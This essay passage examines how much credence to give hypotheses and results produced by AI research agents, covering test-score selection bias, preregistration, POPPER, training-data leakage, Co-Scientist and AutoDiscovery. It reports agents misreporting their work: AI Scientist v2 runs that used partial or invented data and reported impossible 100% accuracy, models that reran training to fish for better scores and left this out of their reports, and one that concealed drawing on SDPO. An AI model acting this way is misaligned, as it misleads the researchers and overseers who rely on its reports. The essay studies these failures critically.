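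With the original scores, The AI Scientist v2 never chose the candidate that was worst in training and validation. After the reversal, it chose that candidate in 49% of 200 trials. The change was smaller for Agent Laboratory, from 1% to 10%, but it chose the best candidate only 43.5% of the time, down from 78.5%.

A high score on test data is some evidence that a method works, so it is reasonable to prefer a method that scores well. But it is a mistake to report that score as if it had played no part in the choice, because the chosen method's score will usually be inflated, as with the best of Chen's hundred ideas. Developers could prevent this by hiding the test scores until the system has chosen a method. The systems in the audit ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones, but any system whose selection step has access to the test scores is open to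 the same bias.

The audit also found that in 5 of 20 runs of one experiment, The AI Scientist v2 either used only part of the data it had received or made up its own, and the papers did not always mention it. Luo and colleagues had deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so an honest run could reach only about 80% or 70% accuracy, but three of the five runs reported 100%.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether an AI reviewer could detect such faults. To test it on selection by test score, they gave it 200 projects, half of which had that fault. With only the paper, it flagged 32% of the faulty projects and 25% of the sound ones. With the logs and code as well, it flagged 67% and 27%. A flag multiplies the odds that a project is faulty by about 1.3 with the paper alone and 2.5 with the logs and code. They recommend that journals require logs and code, which seems right,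 but this reviewer could be used only to pick papers for a closer look. If one project in ten were faulty, 78% of its flags would be false alarms even with the logs and code.

### Remedies that need new data

Preregistration is meant to limit the search before it starts, whereas logs and reruns deal with a search that has already happened. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a version for studies in which AI agents are the subjects. In these studies, researchers give language models the sort of tasks that psychologists give people, and can vary the model, the wording of the prompt and many other settings for pennies. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

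Researchers who use Vaccaro's template register the exact model, the full prompts, the settings and the rules for excluding answers. They must list any variations they plan to try and report the results of all of them. If a later stage depends on earlier results, they must state the rule in advance, such as using harder questions if accuracy exceeds 90%.

John Horton and two co-authors argued in 2023 that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because nothing else discourages researchers from trying versions until one works. Researchers could still search first and then register the winning version, so the template asks how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. This check relies on honest answers, though lying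 would be riskier if researchers also had to publish their raw outputs.

Researchers can easily collect new data in these experiments. But if they chose a prompt because it produced anchoring, running it again on the same model will probably produce anchoring again. That would support a claim about that prompt and model, but not about language models in general. Testing the broader claim requires prompts and models that had no part in the search.

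When an agent does the analysis, the researcher can specify all of it in the prompt before the agent sees any data, or let the agent explore one part of the data and test its hypothesis on the rest. Gunsilius and colleagues accept that either method could avoid the selection problem, but object that both limit the flexibility that makes agents useful. That loss of flexibility seems minor when data are plentiful, but with 46 countries or 410 restaurants, setting aside half would make a real effect much harder to detect.

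In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that no amount of reanalysis can replace new experiments. They gave two agents the same American health survey. The first had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the second had to find no such link. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The first reported that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower for every 10 units of vitamin D, with a p-value of 0.0006, and the second reported a p-value of 0.855.

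The two results conflict less than their p-values suggest. The second agent gave its estimate per unit of vitamin D. For 10 units, its 95% interval runs from −0.05 to +0.06, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was too imprecise to contradict the first. Even so, people who read only the first report would get a very different impression from people who read only the second.

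Fa and Culjak contrast this with software, where an agent can run its program to see whether it works. An agent that only analyses existing data has no such check, and more analysis mostly adds plausible stories. They propose that every claim from an agent should come with the best attempt to refute it. Scientists used to skip such attempts because they took too long, but an agent can make them with very little time and effort.

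That would be an improvement, but the vitamin D example shows its limits. An agent told to make an effect disappear can search for an analysis that does so, and the result is then as much a product of selection as the original claim. Fa and Culjak therefore also want agents to design experiments for which rival explanations predict different results. The inspector's test of a spare strip in boiled water is a simple example, and its result means the same thing however many explanations she considered first.

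### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

An agent that keeps testing a hypothesis will eventually get a significant result by chance. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) describes POPPER, a system that deals with this problem. One agent proposes something that should be true if the hypothesis is, a second discards the proposal if it isn't relevant enough to the hypothesis, and a third runs the test. The first agent then uses the results so far to design another test.

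To combine the results, POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, which works like the payout of a fair bet. Suppose someone starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis before every test. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The bettor can therefore stop whenever they like and still keep the rate of false alarms at 5%. One standard conversion is

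e = 1 / (2√p)

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by five, and a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged. Starting with $1, results of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.01 therefore produce $25, which is enough to reject the null hypothesis. A single test would need a p-value of about 0.0006, much stricter than the usual 0.05. The threshold is stricter because this method allows the decision to continue testing to be made after each result.

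Fa and Culjak report that POPPER judged hypotheses about as well as biologists with doctorates in data analysis, in a fraction of the time. It needs no record of how the hypothesis arose, but its bets are fair only if the hypothesis and each test are independent of the data the test uses. If an agent noticed a pattern in a database and POPPER then tested it on the same records, the outcome of the first bet would already be known. A fair test would need different records or a new experiment.

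So far POPPER has worked only with existing databases, and its guarantee covers only errors due to chance. Fa and Culjak point to one of its false positives, in which it found a significant link between a genetic variant and the activity of a gene in white blood cells, and treated the link as evidence of a regulatory role that the gene did not have. The conclusion in such a case can be wrong even when the statistics are correct, because another, untested explanation would have produced the same link.

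## How much to believe a hypothesis that an AI system invents: evidence of 2025 and 2026

POPPER's bets are fair only if the data had no influence on the hypothesis. A scientist can ensure this by running a new experiment. It is harder to tell which data are new to a language model, because it learned from a large share of everything people have published. Its training text may have contained the evidence, the hypothesis or both, so an apparent prediction may be recall. The model keeps no record of which text gave it an idea, so asking it doesn't show whether the prediction was recall. If it is repeating a published answer, its success is no evidence of a reliable method, just as in Maher's example of the subject who read back a list of coin tosses.

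A hypothesis that an AI system recalls keeps whatever support the published experiments gave it. But recall does harm when people take the success as evidence that the system invents good hypotheses, and so believe its next idea, which nobody has tested.

Suppose a good system's first choice is right 30% of the time and a poor one's 3% of the time, and someone thinks it equally likely that a new system is good or poor. If the answer could not have reached the system, one correct answer raises the credence that it is good from 0.5 to 0.91. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the answer was in the training text, and that either kind of system would then have repeated it:

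P(correct given good) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44

P(correct given poor) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.224

The credence now rises only to 0.66. A modest suspicion of a leak removes most of the value of the test.

### Keeping the answer out of reach

One safeguard is to ask about a result that nobody has published. Each result is useful only for a short time, since later models' training data will include it. The person asking also knows the answer and may unintentionally hint at it.

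Another approach is to use a model trained only on texts from before the discovery. In the strictest version, someone would train a model only on texts written before November 1915 and ask it to explain Mercury's orbit. Success would be impressive if no later editions or misdated scans had slipped into the training data. Failure would show much less, because the model would have far less text to learn from than a modern one. The questioner would also have to decide which facts to give the model, which is hard to do fairly when you already know that the answer is general relativity.

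An easier version relies on the date at which an ordinary model's training text ends. *SciPredict* asks models to predict the outcomes of real experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, using only papers that appeared after March 2025, by which time the training text of the leading models had ended. This protection ends once models trained on later text come out. The dates are also easy to get wrong. When *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* reported how well models could fill in missing parts of papers, a reader objected that most of the models could have seen most of the papers, and the researchers conceded in reply that the cutoff dates were wrong. The study had also checked for memorisation by asking a model whether it recognised each paper, which is a weak check because a model might draw on a text without being able to identify it.

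An AI system can't recall laws that were made up for a test. ARIA, a British government research agency, describes such a test in *Can an AI scientist really discover knowledge*. Its AI scientist, Albert, has up to 24 hours to experiment with simulated instruments in five virtual worlds with hidden rules, and must then submit its best theory. ARIA says this tests how Albert searches, not whether it can make real discoveries. Designers also make sure that a virtual world's rules can be found, and there is no such guarantee for the real world.

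### The antibiotic-resistance finding

The best-known test to use an unpublished result was of Co-Scientist, which Google built from several copies of its Gemini model. Some copies propose hypotheses, and others criticise, rank and revise them. José Penadés and Tiago Costa, microbiologists at Imperial College London, had been studying pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which carry genes for antibiotic resistance from one bacterium to another. A cf-PICI builds its own protein shell but needs a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to get into a new cell. The team wanted to explain how the same cf-PICIs had reached several species of bacteria. Their experiments showed that cf-PICIs use tails from many different phages, and that different tails let them enter different hosts.

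According to Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, the team had been thinking about the topic for more than ten years and chose a question that recent unpublished experiments had answered. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* reports that Co-Scientist returned five ranked explanations within two days, and that the first was the team's own. Penadés was so surprised that he wrote to Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, which it did not.

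So the system didn't read the answer, but it had help. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) write in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* that it had "only minimal background information". Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) specifies that it had the research question, the introduction to Costa's study and the list of references. Knowing the result changes how researchers write an introduction, and they cite the papers that lead up to that result.

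The papers given to the system included the team's own from 2023, which described how these elements take phage tails to spread. At the time, the researchers thought that a cf-PICI could take a tail only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later found that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. The system therefore had to extend a published idea by dropping one restriction, and it may have done so because it overlooked the restriction. Penadés has said that all the pieces were already published and that the system put them together.

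Combining published findings is a large part of science, and the researchers who published the 2023 paper had not taken the step at once. But comparing the system's two days with the team's ten years is misleading, because the team spent much of that time on experiments and the system did none. The system produced a guess that deserved high credence only because Penadés already had the evidence for it.

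### What one match says about the other ideas

The match tells us nothing new about phage tails, but it is some evidence about Co-Scientist. Suppose that with those hints a good system would have ranked the right answer first 60% of the time and a poor one 20% of the time. The match then raises the credence that the system is good from 0.5 to 0.75. With the earlier success rates of 30% and 3% for questions without such hints, the credence in its top answer to the next question should be

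0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.03 ≈ 0.23

Before the match it was 0.165. These rates are guesses, but one success can't raise it much higher unless a good system is nearly always right. The success would count for even less if the system had attempted several hidden results and only this one had become famous. Even a system that is right 3% of the time has a 26% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

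The answers ranked second to fifth have even less support. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) assesses all five answers and reports that some opened new lines of research in the team's laboratories. This shows that those answers are worth pursuing, but not that they are probably true.

Readers also can't use the system's own ranking to tell how likely a hypothesis is to be true. Co-Scientist debates hypotheses in pairs and gives each an Elo rating, as used in chess, based on how often it wins. The criteria include novelty and testability as well as plausibility, so a bold hypothesis can beat one that is more likely to be true. Experts ranked Co-Scientist's outputs against those of three other AI models on 11 research goals, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Its average rank of 2.36 was the best of the four, but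 random ranking would have given 2.5.

Laboratory tests of its other ideas are more informative. In the Co-Scientist paper, Gottweis and colleagues report three sets of them.

| What Co-Scientist proposed | Tested | Worked |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, chosen by experts from its top 30 | 5 | 3 |
| Drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against that leukaemia | 3 | 1 |
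| Targets for treating scarring of the liver | 3 | 2 |

Six successes in eleven is a good record, but experts chose which ideas to test, so they share the credit with the system. Recall may have contributed to the successes in the first row, since doctors had already tried one of the three successful drugs, binimetinib, on patients with advanced forms of the disease, with limited effect. The system did suggest a different use for it. A drug "worked" if it inhibited cells in a dish. KIRA6, the success in the second row, was 18 times as potent against one line of leukaemia cells as against the non-leukaemia comparison cells, but it was less potent against two of the other three leukaemia lines than against the comparison cells. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) calls such hypotheses "largely straightforward", of the form "this drug will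 work for that". Measuring the system's contribution would require running the same tests on drugs that oncologists picked without it.

### Measuring a model's opinion before and after an experiment

Co-Scientist ranks its hypotheses without giving them probabilities, but AutoDiscovery assigns probabilities and uses them to decide what to investigate next. The system, which Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues describe in *AUTODISCOVERY*, receives a dataset but no research question. Its agents propose a hypothesis, write a program to test it on the data, run the program and interpret the output.

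Before the test, the system shows a language model, GPT-4o, the hypothesis alone and asks many times whether it is true. The answers vary because the model picks its words partly at random. After the test, the system asks the same number of times again, now with the results in the prompt. If it asks n times in each round and gets k₁ answers of "true" before and k₂ after, then

prior = (1 + k₁) / (2 + n)

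posterior = (1 + k₁ + k₂) / (2 + 2n)

These are the averages of two beta distributions, curves that show how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is. The extra 1 and 2 come from adding one imaginary "true" and one imaginary "false" to the answers, which keeps the prior from being exactly 0 or 1. If the model answers "true" 6 times out of 30 before the test and 29 times out of 30 after it, the prior is 0.22 and the posterior 0.58.

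"Bayesian surprise" is the distance between the two curves, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average, over the posterior curve, of

ln(height of the posterior curve / height of the prior curve)

It is 0 when the curves are identical and about 9.1 in the example. The system counts a finding as surprising only if the average also crosses 0.5, which means the model's rating of the hypothesis has changed from probably false to probably true, or the reverse.

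Each new hypothesis branches off from an earlier one, and the model sees the results along that branch when it proposes the next. To choose where to branch, the system gives each earlier hypothesis a score:

surprises / visits + C × √(2 ln(parent's visits) / visits)

Here "surprises" and "visits" include everything that has grown from that hypothesis, and C is a constant. The first term favours branches that have often produced surprises. The second favours branches that the system has hardly explored, which might be better than they look. After 500 hypotheses on each of 21 datasets, this search found 5% to 29% more surprises than the alternatives.

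Agarwal and colleagues then asked people with higher degrees in science or engineering whether the findings surprised them too. They were surprised by 67% of the findings from the search for Bayesian surprise. When the system instead asked the model directly whether a finding was surprising, and searched for findings that it rated as surprising, people agreed only 11% of the time. The change in a model's beliefs therefore seems to be a much better guide to human surprise than its answer to a direct question.

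But people agreed only that the findings were surprising, not that they were true, and a search for surprises also turns up flukes. Suppose the system tests 400 hypotheses that look unlikely, of which 20 are true, and that each test detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect. It will find 16 real effects and 19 false ones, so the probability that a surprising positive result is true is about 0.46. In practice, most of the surprises were negative results that led the model to reject a hypothesis it had initially favoured. These can also be flukes if there were too few data to reveal a real effect.

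### Whether an elicited prior is a fair retroactive prior

AutoDiscovery has a model judge a hypothesis without seeing the results, even when earlier results on the same data suggested the hypothesis. This looks like exactly what a retroactive prior requires, and no human scientist can do it. Hooper had to remember what he thought in 2008, and the inspector has to imagine never having seen the strips.

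Removing the results from the prompt doesn't remove them from the training text. Most of the 21 datasets come from published studies. One, for example, covers hurricanes, their names and the deaths they caused. If GPT-4o had learned a study's findings in training, its "prior" already reflected the data, and updating on the same data counts them twice. If a hypothesis deserved a probability of 0.1 before anyone collected the data, and the data favour it by 9 to 1, its posterior should be 0.5. A model that had already learned the published result would start at 0.5 and finish at 0.9.

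The training text is also unbalanced, because journals publish successes much more readily than failures. An idea that five laboratories have tried and dropped can look the same in that text as an idea that nobody has tried, and the prior elicited from the model will then be too high. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much the missing failures can matter. When chemists trained a simpler program on unpublished records that included failed attempts to make certain crystals, it chose better conditions for making new ones than experienced chemists did.

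AutoDiscovery's method of turning answers into numbers adds further errors. It ran the model at a "temperature" of 0.7, a setting that makes the more likely word even more likely. If the model's probability for the word "true" is 0.7, it will answer "true" about 77% of the time. The system also asks about each hypothesis separately, so the priors of rival hypotheses need not add up to 1 or leave room for a catch-all hypothesis.

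The posterior is odder than the prior because it counts the model's initial answers twice. The second round of answers already reflects whatever led to the first, and the formula then adds the first round to the second. If the model answers "true" 0 times out of 30 before the test and 30 times out of 30 after it, the formula still gives only 0.5. This does little harm when the aim is to steer a search, but nobody should read the result as the credence that the hypothesis deserves.

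A prior elicited from a model is therefore best treated as a well-informed outside opinion that may already reflect the result. It is more trustworthy when the hypothesis is about data that were unpublished when the model was trained. Even then, it is useful mainly as a check on the priors of people who want the hypothesis to be true.

### Letting the model propose and a calculation decide

A different design uses the language model only to propose hypotheses from the data. An ordinary program then uses Bayes' theorem to weigh each one by its prior times its likelihood. The prior has to come from something other than the proposals, such as the length of each hypothesis or the judgment of a model that hasn't seen the data. How often the model proposes a hypothesis depends partly on how well it fits the data, so using that frequency as the prior would count the data twice.

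This division of labour is sensible because a language model can suggest dirty strips as an explanation without choosing from a list, and how well the model argues for them doesn't affect the program's assessment. But the program can assess only the hypotheses the model suggests.

Suppose a machine draws at random from the numbers between 1 and 100 that satisfy a hidden rule, and can draw the same number more than once. It produces 16, 4, 64 and 36. A rule that allows 25 numbers, including these four, gives them a likelihood of (1/25)⁴. The last three columns of the table show the posteriors when the model proposes only the first two rules, the first three, or all four.

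| Rule | Numbers allowed | Prior | Two proposed | Three proposed | Four proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Multiples of four | 25 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Square numbers | 10 | 0.05 | – | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Even squares | 5 | 0.005 | – | – | 0.60 |

The arithmetic is correct in every column. But if the true rule is "even squares" and the model proposes neither that rule nor "square numbers", the program settles on "multiples of four". More data make this worse, because every even square is a multiple of four and so no further number will contradict that rule. After ten more draws, its posterior will be 0.9997.

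The data contain a warning sign, since four random multiples of four would all be squares only once in 625 times. But only someone who had already thought of squares would calculate that. The program can reserve some probability for "none of the above", but it then faces the difficulties Salmon described with the likelihood of that hypothesis.

Asking more models for hypotheses may do little to reduce the chance of missing the true one, because the models may all miss the same ideas. Bisht and colleagues gave twelve leading models from four providers the same tasks in two natural sciences, and the models came up with similar hypotheses. The researchers suspect the last stage of training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people prefer, and which other studies have found to make its answers less varied. Similar training texts could have the same effect, and some of the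 agreement may only mean that the evidence pointed one way. If each model misses the true hypothesis 40% of the time, twelve independent models will all miss it about once in 60,000 times, but twelve models that tend to miss the same ideas will all miss it close to 40% of the time. In that case, the failure of twelve models to find a rival explanation is hardly better evidence that none exists than the failure of one.

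### Write-ups that claim too much

AI systems that test their own ideas also write reports that readers might rely on. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a test of whether models could invent a method for training language models as good as a recent human one. The human method, SDPO, has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose two models trained before the SDPO paper appeared, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. It cut them off from the internet and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

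Neither method came close to matching SDPO's improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, and 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for how much it slowed training. Sol also seems to have copied its method from ones it already had access to. Fable's method achieved no real improvement.

The write-ups made the work look better than it was. When progress stalled, both models repeated almost identical training runs, which gives luck more chances to raise the best score. Even if a method is useless, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. Both models had noted in their working that the repeats would inflate the results, and Fable described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out. Both also described their methods at length but barely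 acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

By the time Epoch AI finished the study, newer models had come out whose training text probably included the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score with a method based partly on SDPO. It had searched the code it was given for the word "SDPO" but did not mention SDPO in its report, so anyone who read only the report would have mistaken recall for invention. But neither Astra nor a model given the paper's full text matched the original result, so these systems had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one. In *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026), published in December, the best of 13 models closed only 29.7% of the gap between a working baseline and a perfect score, averaged over 45 tasks in AI research.

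### Agents that gave up too soon

Other agents have erred in the opposite direction. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took research questions from two papers that had not yet been published, so that an agent could not simply recall the answers. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 worth of model use, and asked researchers who had worked on the original papers to grade the results as they would a conference submission. One reviewer gave a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The reviewers may have been harsh, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to compare them with. But neither paper was close to acceptance, and a rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

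The agents' ideas were not the problem. Both reviewers said that the first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and dropped them, starting with the most ambitious. Suppose a hypothesis has a credence of 0.5, and a small test would detect a real effect only 30% of the time, with a 5% rate of false alarms. A negative result should then lower the credence only to

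0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.42

That is a reason to run a larger test. One agent instead tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their case look better. The agents dropped attractive claims when the tests contradicted them, and hedged so heavily that one reviewer found it hard to tell what they had done. Readers therefore can't lower their confidence by the same amount for everything an AI system reports. Fable's claims deserved less credence than it gave them, and some of the ideas that Opus rejected deserved more.

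The agents' reviews of their own papers were more accurate than the papers. A copy of the model, shown only the finished draft, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of review, and it pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

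Rejecting both papers doesn't show that a model can judge hypotheses better than it can investigate them. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. A rejection lowers the credence in a paper's claims only if the reviewer would have been less likely to reject a good paper, and we can't learn that from two bad papers.

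Bisht and colleagues think that such failures come from the way developers build these systems, and that larger models and better tools will not be enough to fix them. They make an exception for mathematics, where a computer can check a proof within seconds. In the natural sciences, making a new material can take months, and somebody then has to interpret the result. Their examples of models that cling to a refuted hypothesis are worrying, but the two agents in the Kirgis study made the opposite mistake and abandoned theirs too quickly. Bisht and colleagues also propose a central public register that would help with either mistake. It would record every hypothesis that an AI system generates, before anyone tests it. Readers could then see Penadés's question beside all the others that people had put to the same system, and count how many of the system's first choices had turned out to be right.
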